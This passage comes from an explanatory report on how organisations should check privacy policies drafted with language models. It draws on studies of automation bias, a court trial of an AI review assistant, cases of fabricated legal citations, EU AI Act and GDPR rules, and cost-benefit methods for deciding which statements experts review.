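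Asking the drafting model to check its own work helps less. Cory and colleagues had each of their eight models review its own labels. Most found more of the relevant text but also added more wrong labels, and the F1 score for identifying requirements fell for six of the eight. A different model, or the same one with different instructions, is more likely to find something new, as the four runs on contradictions showed.

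Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. In an early pilot, Brackin examined 71 pairs of statements that software had flagged and judged 45 to be genuine contradictions. A panel of three models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google dismissed 57 of the 71, so it must have rejected at least 31 of those 45. The models tended to read promises too literally or find a way to reconcile them with the described practice. The comparison relies on one person's judgement, and newer models may do better, but a unanimous panel should count for less than agreement among three independent reviewers.

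The drafter and the reviewing model are most likely to agree on an error when both have the same false information. Suppose a draft has five errors, and the reviewing model catches 90% of the errors its materials allow it to detect. If it can detect all five, it will miss at least one in about 41% of such drafts. If four come from the owner's wrong answers in the questionnaire, and the reviewing model receives the same answers, it will miss those four, however capable it is. It is better for someone else to answer the questions without seeing the draft, and for the reviewing model to look for differences.

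A model that sees only the text of Quayside Books' policy cannot detect that the newsletter service is in the United States or that the shop never deletes closed accounts. It could find both facts if it had access to the contracts and the database. If the draft contains a promise not to share email addresses but also describes an advertising partner that receives them, a model can flag the conflict, but the owner has to decide whether to end the arrangement or withdraw the promise.

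## Setting up review so that people catch errors

A signature on a privacy policy does not show whether the reviewer checked every statement or skimmed the first page, so testing whether human review works requires measuring what reviewers notice. *From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026), an analysis of the rules on AI in New York's courts, sets out the two rates that matter: how often people accept a tool's output when it is right, and how often they notice when it is wrong. Researchers call doing well on both "appropriate reliance".

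A reviewer has to approve correct statements and catch wrong ones, and a single accuracy figure can hide a complete failure at one of these tasks. Suppose the draft policy for Quayside Books contains 100 statements, five of them wrong. An owner who approves everything unread is 95% accurate but catches no errors. Rejecting everything would catch all five errors, but the owner would have to start again.

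No published experiment appears to measure either rate for privacy professionals reviewing a policy. The best evidence comes from court files, medicine and paid online workers.

### A trial with court files

When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the court can rule for the other side by default, and only court staff check the claimant's papers. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied this work at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, in cases where companies had bought unpaid debts and sued the debtors. Staff there receive as many as 30,000 debt collection requests a year and spend about four minutes on each, with more than a dozen requirements to verify.

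An audit of 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented any judgment, such as a claim filed too late. Another 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32% had errors that the company should have had to correct before judgment. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none on these grounds, although six had a major defect.

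The team then built an assistant on the language model GPT-4.1. For each requirement, the software retrieves pages from the case file, and the model picks out the relevant quotations and tables. The software discards any it cannot find in the original file. After this check, the model recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with an explanation that links to the passages.

Sixty-six law students took 80 minutes of training and reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly gave some of them the assistant, while the others used the same files and checklist without it. On the average requirement, students with the assistant were 25.9% faster and their accuracy was 5.3 percentage points higher (about 94%, compared with about 88%), a relative gain of 6.0%.

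The table shows how well each group separated defective cases from sound ones.

| What the defect should have led to | Defective cases | Defective cases caught, without and with the assistant | Sound cases accepted, without and with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judgment | 11 | 73% → 82% | 82% → 91% |
| A smaller judgment | 18 | 61% → 94% | 93% → 91% |
| A corrected claim | 44 | 86% → 89% | 69% → 82% |

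There were few defective cases, so the rises from 73% to 82% and from 86% to 89% are each one extra case. The only large improvement in catching defects was on amounts, where students with the assistant caught six more. Much of the remaining gain came from students no longer rejecting sound cases.

### When the assistant was wrong

These rates concern mistakes in the companies' papers. Worledge and colleagues also compared how the two groups handled the questions on which the assistant's recommendations were wrong. Students with the assistant corrected most of its mistakes. But students without it tended to do slightly better on those questions, so the assistant led some people into errors they would otherwise have avoided. The effect was small on every requirement, and the benefit from correct recommendations outweighed it.

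The students also did little to improve the assistant's recommendations. Averaged over the seven requirements, the recommendations were right about 93% of the time on their own and about 94% after a student's review, a difference that could be due to chance. On one requirement, whether the company had asked for more than it originally claimed, students with the assistant scored 91% and the assistant alone scored 93%. The trial is therefore much better evidence for giving reviewers a good assistant than for having people check its recommendations.

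Experienced staff might do better than students who were new to the task. But the students had an explicit checklist, which is not part of the court's standard procedure, and more time than the court's staff. The researchers plan a year-long study in the court.

Checking a court file is also easier than checking a privacy policy. In the Los Angeles trial, all the evidence was in the file, which averaged about 55 pages, and every question had a yes-or-no answer. The evidence for a privacy policy is scattered across databases, contracts and colleagues' memories, so a policy review will resemble the trial most closely if someone collects the evidence before the reviewer starts.

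### How people handle wrong suggestions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites as an example an experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra effort. The original paper, *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), reports a more complicated result.

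The participants were online workers in the United States. Each saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure above it "according to the AI", and the worker had to decide whether that figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures, so they knew which ones were wrong. They scored the workers' answers on the last seven tables, where four of the seven figures were wrong.

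| Error in the suggestion | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Wrong digits | 82% |
| A real figure from the wrong year or category | about 77% |
| A figure that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

People missed most of the errors that depended on the definitions, even though the definitions were at the bottom of every screen. In a privacy policy, a retention period of 42 months where the schedule gives 24 corresponds to a wrong digit, and a sentence that applies the regulator's 72-hour breach deadline to customers corresponds to the third row. A reviewer without legal training will probably catch the first far more often than the second. Lack of knowledge also makes people reject correct text. When a table's suggestion was right but only someone familiar with emissions accounting could tell, just 21% of people accepted it.

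Beck and colleagues required some workers, chosen at random, to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. As the safety report says, these workers missed more wrong suggestions. They also rejected fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%. The extra work seems to have made them less willing to reject any suggestion, right or wrong. That is a bad tradeoff for a privacy policy, where a missed falsehood usually does more harm than an unnecessary query. The researchers suggest having different people flag errors and correct them, so that a reviewer could mark "24 months" as doubtful without having to find the true period.

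People with a favourable view of AI missed more errors than sceptics did. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference, perhaps because it was only £0.75 or because the task was hard whatever the pay. It also didn't matter whether the first three suggestions were all right or all wrong. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it's unclear how many errors people missed because they trusted the AI and how many they missed because the tables were difficult.

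Professionals doing their own work may be less easily misled by AI. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compares nine studies that found automation bias with four that did not. In all four, experts performed tasks from their own field, whereas many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result.

Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could change their minds. Over 560 assessments, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgement 38 times (7%), and right advice led them to correct a mistaken one 29 times. The 560 include assessments where the advice was right, so the rate at which wrong advice misled them was higher than 7%.

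Ignoring correct AI advice may be a more common mistake than following incorrect advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares members of the public with cadets at the US Military Academy on an identification task, again with AI advice after a first answer. Members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of cases and cadets in 3.9%. Both groups ignored correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice, and the cadets' training did not seem to make them more likely to accept correct advice. Teaching privacy reviewers to distrust a drafting tool could likewise make them accept fewer of its errors without making them accept more of its correct suggestions.

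### Review that exists only on paper

Williams argues that legal institutions prescribe review without knowing whether it catches errors. New York's rules and guidance direct lawyers to understand their AI tools, verify the output and certify that they have done so. To decide how much to verify, a lawyer needs to know how often the tool fails at a given task, how serious its failures are and how likely a reviewer is to notice them. Williams found some studies of failure rates, each limited to particular tools at one point in time, but no body of evidence that covers all three factors.

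Without evidence, institutions rely on procedures such as written policies, training courses, checklists and small private trials. An auditor can inspect a written policy, and a lawyer's certificate shows that a review took place, but neither shows whether the review caught any errors. Private trials do produce evidence, but the people who run them seldom record or share the results. Williams gives the example of *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 federal case in Mississippi, in which a lawyer filed documents containing invented material even though the law firm's written policy required independent verification of AI output. The court ordered the lawyer to take training courses on AI.

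Reviewers can find omissions in a privacy policy by checking the draft against the list of required information in Articles 13 and 14 of the GDPR, which takes much less work than writing a new policy. Williams's claim that reviewing a document cannot reveal what it omits, even in principle, because the reviewer would have to do the whole task again, is therefore too strong for privacy policies. It may be true of a legal brief, where the missing authority could be any of thousands of cases. It also applies to facts that no list or record contains, such as an advertising partner that only the marketing manager knows about.

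Court decisions on fabricated citations are the most visible evidence that nominal review fails. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of cases in which someone relied on material that AI had invented. It contained about 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025), 1,598 on 9 June 2026 (Law Gazette, 2026) and 2,334 by 23 November (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, ABA Journal, 2026). Searching for the invented cases before filing could have revealed that they did not exist.

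The total number of cases is weaker evidence about professional review than its size suggests. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) points out that most of the cases involve people representing themselves. Charlotin told Robert that there were not that many cases, all things considered. New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth, and he mainly credits better models and tools. If he is right, courts see fewer fabrications mainly because the software produces fewer, and people may be reviewing no more carefully than before. The database also can't be used to calculate what share of false citations reviewers catch, since nobody counts the ones that lawyers remove before filing or the ones that everyone overlooks.

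Invented cases are the easiest kind of error to find. One public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) described legal research tools that cite real cases for principles the cases do not support. These answers sound reasonable, and only someone who reads the case will find the error.

*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a legal brief that still misrepresented cases after it was corrected. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware business dispute, one side told the court that the other's brief contained fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions. The lawyer responsible admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying its citations, and filed a new version the next day. It dropped the quotation marks around the false quotations but described the cases just as inaccurately. According to Brinsa, this happened at a firm that already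 had a policy on AI and had given training to over 200 of its staff, and the lawyer chaired its AI subcommittee. The lawyer had to pay $2,500 under the court's order. Someone who fixes a wrong article number in a privacy policy can make the same mistake by not checking the sentence around it.

### If the model drafts better than the person

People also write deficient policies without a language model, as the businesses in California's enforcement cases did. In Los Angeles, the assistant was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements. If a model makes fewer mistakes than the person checking it, review could waste time or even make the text worse.

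Recent drafting tests give this objection some support, though none covers a privacy policy. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), law students completed realistic tasks with or without GPT-4. The task closest to compliance work was a one-page section of an employee handbook on the right to take breaks to express breast milk, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Across the tasks, GPT-4 made the students much faster but improved their work only slightly and inconsistently.

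A newer trial, published in April 2026, used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Midwest Frontier AI. About 100 law students summarised legal sources, applied them to a client's problem and revised a memo. Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* reports that students who used AI on the sources did 50% to 70% better at that stage, and also did better at the next, which everyone completed without AI. In the last stage, everyone used AI to revise, and some of the strongest memos got worse. Both trials compare people with and without AI, not a model's draft before and after human review.

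Williams also cites a study in which law professors generally preferred AI answers on contract law to answers by other professors. The researchers asked which answer would be better for students and did not score correctness against a fixed standard, so the professors could have preferred a fluent answer that was wrong. Vendors' comparisons deserve even more caution, because the seller may choose the task, the human competitor and the measure of success. Williams notes that witnesses at a New York hearing warned courts not to take vendors' claims "at face value".

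Whether review improves a draft depends on three quantities. Let *e* be the share of the draft's statements that are wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of correct statements that the reviewer changes into wrong ones. After review, the share of wrong statements is *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*. Review reduces the number of errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*.

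Suppose a reviewer checks two drafts of 100 statements each, and catches 70% of the errors but introduces errors into 2% of the correct statements. These rates are invented.

| | Draft with 5 errors | Draft with 1 error |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the reviewer misses | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| Errors the reviewer adds | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Errors after review | 3.4 | 2.3 |

The same reviewer can improve a draft that has many errors and more than double the errors in a draft that has few, by changing correct statements into wrong ones. As models get better, the rate of these mistaken changes matters more. An organisation can lower it by allowing reviewers to change a statement only when they have evidence against it.

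The share of errors a reviewer catches depends on what they know as well as how carefully they read. The owner of Quayside Books may write worse and know much less law than any current model, but can still correct a false statement about closed accounts if the model has no access to the shop's records. A reviewer with no information or expertise that the model lacks is unlikely to improve its draft.

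### Working practices and the evidence for them

The best-supported practice is to put the source passage beside each claim. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024) tested two kinds of AI help on law students reading legal complaints. Worledge and colleagues report that highlighting the relevant passages cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. They also cite research in which people accepted more wrong recommendations when given explanations of a model's reasoning, but fewer when given evidence they could check. The support for this practice is still indirect, because no group in the Los Angeles trial received recommendations without citations.

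Software should copy the passage shown to the reviewer directly from the source, as the Los Angeles assistant did, because a model can alter a passage when retyping it. The reviewer also needs the surrounding paragraphs, where a statute may contain an exception or a contract may name a second recipient. For claims that contain "only" or "never", the display should list the places someone searched.

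A second practice is to ask reviewers for their own answer before they see the draft. The privacy policymaker asks the person who runs the database "How long do we keep order records, and how do you know?" rather than "Is 24 months right?", and then compares the answer with the draft. Someone who has already said "we never delete them" can't just agree to a plausible figure. The idea is sensible but largely untested. In both the tumour-cell and the identification experiments, everyone answered before seeing the advice, and some still gave up a correct answer afterwards. Neither experiment had a group that saw the advice immediately, so the results don't show whether answering first helped.

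People also stick with wrong first answers, as the cadets' reluctance to follow correct advice suggests. When the reviewer's answer and the draft differ, someone has to check the deletion logs to see which is right, if either. Asking every question twice takes time, so it makes sense to reserve this method for claims that would do serious harm if false.

Planting errors is the most direct way to measure a reviewer's catch rate. *Bias in the Loop* did this with people, and Beck and colleagues suggest scattering deliberately wrong items throughout a task. *Who Checks the Citations?* applied the method to software, using 1,300 excerpts from legal briefs with inserted errors. With search, GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but its combined score, which also accounts for false alarms, was 55.0%, implying that only about four in ten of its warnings were correct. A second model used as a checker needs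 the same test as a person, measuring both the share of errors it catches and the share of its warnings that are correct.

An organisation can run its own test in four steps:

1. Take a copy of a policy that someone has already checked carefully, and insert factual and legal errors, including deletions. Keep a list of them.
2. Give the copy to a reviewer, along with the evidence they would normally have. Reviewers should know that such tests happen, but not which documents contain planted errors.
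3. Count the planted errors the reviewer catches, separately for each type, and the correct statements they wrongly reject.
4. Destroy the altered copy, so that nobody publishes it by mistake.

The separate counts matter because an average would hide a gap like the one between 82% for wrong digits and 31% for broken definitions. Small tests are also imprecise. If a reviewer catches 16 of 20 planted errors, the measured rate is 80%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%. If the reviewer catches 80 of 100, the range narrows to 71% to 87%. Most small firms will never review enough text for a test that large, but a trade association or a law firm with many similar clients could pool results. Pooling would also address Williams's complaint that organisations each run small tests that nobody can compare, provided the organisations record the tool's version and the type of error.

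Planted errors can also help give a rough estimate of how many real errors remain in a draft after review. Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 16 planted errors, or 75%, and also finds six real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the draft contained about eight (6 ÷ 0.75), so about two remain. Real errors are often harder to find, because people tend to plant mistakes that are easy to think of, so the estimate is more likely to be too low than too high.

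The method is sound for measuring review, but there is little evidence that it makes reviewers better. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (John, Singh and Panachakel, 2026) surveyed 380 Indian law students about how often they verify AI citations. Students who had encountered fabricated citations several times rated their checking 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had encountered none. Seeing a tool fail may make people check more, but people who check more also find more fabrications. The ratings were also self-reported.

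The evidence for limiting how much each person reviews is weakest of all. The Los Angeles staff had four minutes per case, whereas the assistants who prepared the researchers' reference answers took about 14 minutes and found many defects that the court had let through. But the assistants also had detailed guidelines, and three of them assessed every case, so time was not the only difference. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, automation bias occurred about 7% of the time with or without time pressure, although the resulting estimates seemed to be further from the truth under pressure. Beck and colleagues found that workers who spent longer on the whole task missed fewer errors, after adjusting for other differences between people, but also rejected more correct suggestions.

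There is no published figure for how many pages of a privacy policy someone can check properly in a day. An organisation can set its own limit by planting errors early and late in a review session. If a reviewer catches most of the errors planted in the first hour but few of those in the third, the session is too long.

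## Deciding which statements need an expert

Reviewers cannot give every sentence the same attention, so an organisation has to decide who checks each statement in a draft and how thoroughly. Several recent rules require or encourage people to review text that AI helped to write, but they barely apply to an ordinary company's privacy policy.

### Rules for lawyers and court papers

The American Bar Association, a national association of lawyers, issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. As Williams describes it, lawyers should understand what a tool can and cannot do, and check its output in proportion to the tool and the task. They may draw on other people's expertise, and may check less if earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". A lawyer who has tested a tool on many lists of GDPR rights could therefore spend less time checking the next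 list, but those tests would not justify trusting the tool on Californian law.

The ABA's ethics opinion on generative AI is not binding, as Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework* points out. Lawyers' binding duties come from their own state's professional rules, such as New York's requirement of competence. Those rules cover a lawyer who drafts a privacy policy for a client, but not a founder who drafts one without a lawyer.

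New York's courts added Part 161 to their rules on 1 June 2026. Under the New York Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), lawyers and parties may use AI to prepare court papers and should not have to disclose it. The requirement to review the result is in a model rule that each court may adopt or ignore. Where a court adopts it, anyone who uses AI, including people who represent themselves, must review the paper carefully and make sure that it contains no invented cases, statutes or other material. Their signature certifies the review, and the court can penalise them if it was inadequate. Even without the model rule, a signature certifies that the paper contains no false statement of material fact.

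Part 161 covers only documents that a lawyer or party prepares for submission to a court. It does not cover a policy on a company's website, even if someone submits that policy as evidence. If customers sue the company and its lawyer uses AI to write a brief about the policy, Part 161 covers the brief.

### Oversight and labelling under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. For some biometric identification systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

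The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement among the high-risk uses. Drafting a company's privacy policy is not a high-risk use. If an employer uses AI to screen job applicants, Article 14 will cover the screening system but not the language model that drafts their privacy notice.

It does not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the act's Annex III, such as those above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. This regulation is already law, unlike the GDPR amendments still under negotiation.

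Article 50(4) more plausibly covers a privacy policy. It requires an organisation to label AI-generated text that it publishes to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. This rule has applied since 2 August 2026. The amendments did not delay it, but they gave the makers of existing systems until 2 December 2026 to meet a separate duty to mark AI output in a machine-readable way.

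The European Commission (2026), the EU's executive body, has written guidelines on these terms. It approved their content on 20 July 2026, with formal adoption to follow once translations were ready (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). A privacy policy is published and informs the public, but it is unclear whether it concerns a matter of public interest, which the guidelines define as something relevant to society at large that merits public debate or scrutiny. Their list of topics includes fundamental rights, which in the EU include data protection. The guidelines cover an investor report on a listed company's website but not ordinary product descriptions, and their examples do not mention privacy policies.

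A bookshop's account of how it handles orders is probably outside Article 50(4). The argument for including a policy is stronger when it comes from a tax authority or a social network with millions of users. An organisation in doubt can meet the conditions for the exemption, which ask for little more than a sound review would involve anyway:

- Someone with relevant knowledge examines the substance and at least checks the facts. A spelling check, a cursory approval or a review by another AI system does not count.
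- A person or organisation takes legal responsibility for the publication, with public contact details. A controller's policy already has to give its own.
- AI makes no substantive changes after sign-off, which is a named person's recorded approval of a specific version. Such changes void the exemption.

A policy published before 2 August 2026 needs no label, but the rule covers one published in September, even if a model drafted it in July. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized businesses, the limit is the lower of the two.

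As amended, Article 4 of the AI Act requires organisations that use AI, including companies that draft with a language model, to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but it does not require anyone to check a draft.

### Why Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply

Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions that software makes without human involvement. It covers only decisions about the person that have a legal or similarly significant effect on them, such as an automatic credit check that refuses a customer a loan. A tool that drafts a privacy policy does not make a decision about any particular customer, even if nobody reads the draft before publication.

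Article 22 affects what the policy must contain, because Articles 13 and 14 require the controller to disclose the automated decisions it covers. Recognising these decisions can take legal knowledge. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A lender therefore cannot assume that Article 22 is irrelevant just because a clerk approves each refusal.

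### Comparing the cost of a check with the harm it prevents

Where the law does not say who must check a statement, the organisation can estimate whether a check is worth its cost. The expected harm from a statement is

*p* × *c* × *u*,

where *p* is the chance that it is wrong, *c* is the cost if the error goes unnoticed, and *u* is the chance that it does. Engineers use the same three factors to rank the ways a machine can fail, and Williams applies them to legal AI.

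Review reduces *u*. If nobody else would notice the error, *u* is 1 without review and 1 − *d* with it, where *d* is the share of errors the reviewer catches. Reviewing *n* statements at a cost of *r* each then gives a net gain of *n*(*pcd* − *r*).

All the numbers in this example are invented. A draft has 120 statements, and a reviewer catches 80% of errors at a cost of 0.5 units per statement. If one unit is €50, reviewing a statement costs €25 and the most serious errors cost €5,000 each.

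| Statements | Number | Chance of error | Cost of an error | Harm without review | Harm prevented | Cost of review | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 60 | 1% | 1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 30 | −29.5 |
| Recipients and retention | 40 | 5% | 20 | 40 | 32 | 20 | +12 |
| Legal basis, transfers and children | 20 | 5% | 100 | 100 | 80 | 10 | +70 |

The organisation gains 82 units by reviewing only the second and third groups, compared with 52.5 by reviewing everything. The decision to review statements about recipients and retention is sensitive to the error rate. If a better tool reduced that rate from 5% to 2%, the net gain from review would fall from +12 to −7.2. Reviewing that group stops being worthwhile when the error rate falls to about 3.1%. For the last group, the threshold is about 0.6%. Reviewing the last group would also be worthwhile if an error caused a loss of 15 units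 instead of 100, so a rough estimate is enough for that group.

The same calculation can show whether to use an expert. Suppose someone without legal training catches 31% of the errors in the last group, the rate at which untrained workers caught errors of definition in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. The net gain would be 21 units. A lawyer who catches 80% but charges five times as much would raise it to 30, so the lawyer is worth the higher fee. Having the same lawyer check recipients and retention would lose 68 units, even if the lawyer caught 80% of those errors. In practice a lawyer would probably catch fewer, because the evidence is in the company's systems.

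An organisation that uses this method should count harm to the people whose data it handles, as well as harm to itself. Otherwise the calculation will favour skipping checks wherever enforcement is weak. For example, if the shop's policy leaves out the right to complain, a customer can lose the chance of a remedy, even though the shop may lose nothing if no regulator notices. The organisation should also count omissions, so each item that the law requires needs its own entry, whether or not the draft mentions it.

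An average can also understate a rare but ruinous loss, so a small firm may sensibly pay more than the formula suggests to avoid a fine that would close it. The result only helps the firm decide where to spend effort. The controller remains responsible for a false statement even if checking it would have cost more than the expected harm.

### Sorting statements by reviewer

For tools that lawyers use, Taranukhin and Shwartz suggest asking whether a lawyer would need to cite authority for the statement in a memo. "We keep order records for 24 months" wouldn't need a citation, but "We rely on our legitimate interests" would. The test identifies the legal statements, but a lawyer doesn't need to review all of them each time. A lawyer can decide once which rights a GDPR policy must list, and software can then check every draft against that list. No fixed list can settle whether a particular shop's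 interests outweigh its customers', because that depends on the facts.

| Typical statement | Who or what should check it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The controller's name and address | A rule | Software can compare them with the company register. |
| The list of people's rights | A rule that a lawyer has approved | The required list stays the same until the law or its conditions change. |
| The same retention period in every section | A rule | Software can compare the sections. |
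| Types of data collected | Someone who knows the system | A form or an outside component may collect more than the inventory shows. |
| Recipients | Someone who knows the system, plus whoever signs contracts | Staff may send data by routes that no code reveals. |
| How long the organisation keeps data | Someone who knows the system | The written schedule may differ from what the database does. |
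| How to opt out | Someone who knows the system | Someone has to try the form and see whether the tracking stops. |
| Legal basis | A person with legal knowledge | The choice depends on the purpose and on people's interests. |
| Safeguards for transfers abroad | A person with legal knowledge | They depend on the destination and the contract. |
| Data about children | A person with legal knowledge | In the EU, the age at which a child can consent to online services varies by country from 13 to 16. |
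| "We do not sell your data" | Both people | Under California law, a sale can include an exchange for something other than money. |

The last row shows why sorting single claims works better than sorting whole sentences. An engineer can establish that an advertising company receives customers' browsing data, and the person who negotiated the contract knows what the shop gets in return. A lawyer then decides whether the exchange counts as a sale. Data transfers abroad often need the same division of work. In TikTok's case, engineers could have reported the remote access from China, but recognising it as a transfer took legal knowledge.

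A language model can sort the claims first and propose an answer for each. Taranukhin and Shwartz accept such help for evaluating legal AI but want an expert to confirm the model's proposals on high-risk claims, since audits have found that models used as judges make the same kinds of error as the models they judge. The same caution makes sense for a privacy policy, because if the model labels a sentence about children as routine, nobody with legal knowledge will see it.

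**A new jurisdiction.** Suppose Quayside Books, the invented shop in Galway, starts selling to customers in California. Software could handle its list of people's rights, but that list came from the GDPR. A lawyer must first decide whether California's privacy law applies, since it exempts many small businesses. If it does, the lawyer must approve new criteria before software can use them. The tool's record on European law is weak evidence of its accuracy elsewhere, as Alrajeh's results on Saudi law showed. Once the lawyer has approved the new criteria, software can handle the routine items again.

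**A new use of data.** The shop already uses order histories to deliver books and now wants to use them to recommend titles. The types of data have not changed, so checking them against the inventory would not reveal the new purpose, and the person who builds the feature has to report it. Someone with legal knowledge then decides whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, which legal basis it needs and whether customers can object. Using the same data to improve the order page's layout would probably need only a quick check by the person who runs the page. Meta also divides its privacy reviews by risk.

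**Sensitive data.** The GDPR gives extra protection to data about matters such as health, religion and sexual orientation. A search for these terms will miss "order history", even though a customer's orders might include several books on living with a particular illness. The Court of Justice held in 2024 that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy can be health data, even when the medicines don't require a prescription. A book is weaker evidence of illness than a medicine, because people buy books as gifts or out of curiosity. The shop's draft therefore needs a legal opinion on whether its order history is health data, especially if the recommendation feature sorts customers by the illnesses they read about.

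Once the statements are sorted, a firm without a lawyer on staff can save money by paying for an opinion on the 20 legal statements, with the facts already attached, instead of asking a lawyer to read all 120.

### Reviewing everything or checking a sample

The main argument for reviewing every statement is that the sorting can be wrong. In the example, reviewing the 60 routine statements loses 29.5 units if all of them really are routine. Each one that belongs in the legal basis and transfers group would improve the result by about 4 units, so full review would produce a net gain if at least eight of the 60 were in the wrong group. An organisation that has never sorted its statements could easily misplace that many. It makes sense to review the first policy in full and compare the errors found with the sorting. Someone should also read every later policy through once for contradictions,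 which a claim-by-claim check can miss.

However, full review takes attention away from the statements that matter most and gives reviewers more chances to replace correct statements with wrong ones. In the example, reviewing everything is still better than reviewing nothing, by 52.5 units.

In large lawsuits, software searches millions of documents for relevant ones, and lawyers already check a sample to estimate how many it missed. Williams notes that courts have accepted this for over a decade and says it works because the software sorts a fixed set of documents, people can establish the right answer for a sample at reasonable cost, and the legal standard is itself a rate. Williams argues that none of these conditions holds for a document that a language model generates.

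For a single privacy policy, the objection to random sampling is convincing. If three of 120 statements are false, a random sample of 12 will contain none of them about 73% of the time. Even if reviewers find one error in the sample, the others stay online. The law also sets no acceptable percentage of false statements, so a low error rate does not excuse any of them.

The objection is weaker for a law firm or software company that produces hundreds of policies with the same tool. Privacy policies repeat the same kinds of statement far more than legal briefs do, and an engineer can often check whether a statement is true by looking at the system. Sampling across policies can show which kinds of statement need less attention. Sampling suits routine statements, where an occasional error does little harm. It can also detect a faulty clause that recurs in many drafts, but it is a poor reason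 to leave an individual client's legal basis unchecked.

### Evidence that would justify less review

An organisation that wants to review less needs the tool's error rate for each kind of statement, not just its overall accuracy. The invented costs above are enough to calculate how many statements in a row would have to be correct before the organisation could be 95% confident that review is no longer worth its cost.

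| Statements | Error rate at which review stops paying | Correct statements needed in a row | Policies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients and retention | 3.1% | 95 | 3 |
| Legal basis, transfers and children | 0.6% | 480 | 24 |

These numbers assume that errors are independent and that testers notice all of them. If testers catch only 80% of errors, the 480 rises to about 600. Errors in one policy tend to cluster, so testing statements from many organisations is more informative than testing many statements from one. A small shop would have to rely on someone else's independent test of the tool.

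The testers also need to work out the right answers from deletion logs, contracts and the law rather than from the tool's draft. Williams warns that a high acceptance rate on first review may reflect a reliable tool or a lenient reviewer. A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence, because customers can rarely see what happens to their data. For example, General Motors allegedly sold driving data for about four years.

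The test has to match the tool's real use. A tool that summarises short documents well may fail on long ones, and one that works for one state's law may fail on another's. Williams adds that a model's performance can change even when its name does not. An organisation that reduces review because a tool did well in a test should therefore repeat the test when the supplier changes the model, the law changes, or the organisation's own systems no longer resemble those in the test.

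Better models will probably meet this standard first for statements that software can check against a reliable record, such as cited articles and, if the tool can read the logs, retention periods. In the example, if a tool with that access cut the error rate for recipients and retention to 1%, routine human review of those statements would be wasteful. The organisation could then check a few of them in each new policy and return to reviewing them all after any serious error. The organisation has to choose a purpose or legal basis itself, so accuracy tests alone cannot justify removing people from that choice.

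## Organising approval and keeping the policy accurate

After an organisation decides who should check each statement, it has to combine their answers into one text and have someone approve it. The people involved often work in different departments, and most of them will never read the whole policy.

### From request to publication

| Step | Who does it | What they pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Whoever wants a new feature, supplier or use of data | What will change, why and when |
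| Facts | The people who run the systems, and whoever signs the contracts | Answers with evidence attached |
| Draft | The privacy policymaker, with a drafting tool | Text with a visible gap wherever an answer is missing |
| Factual check | The people who supplied the facts | Corrections, or confirmation of each sentence |
| Legal check | A person with legal knowledge | Corrections, and a list of decisions that someone has to make |
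| Sign-off | A person with authority over the practices described | Approval of one specific version |
| Publication | Whoever runs the website | Confirmation that the live page matches the approved version |

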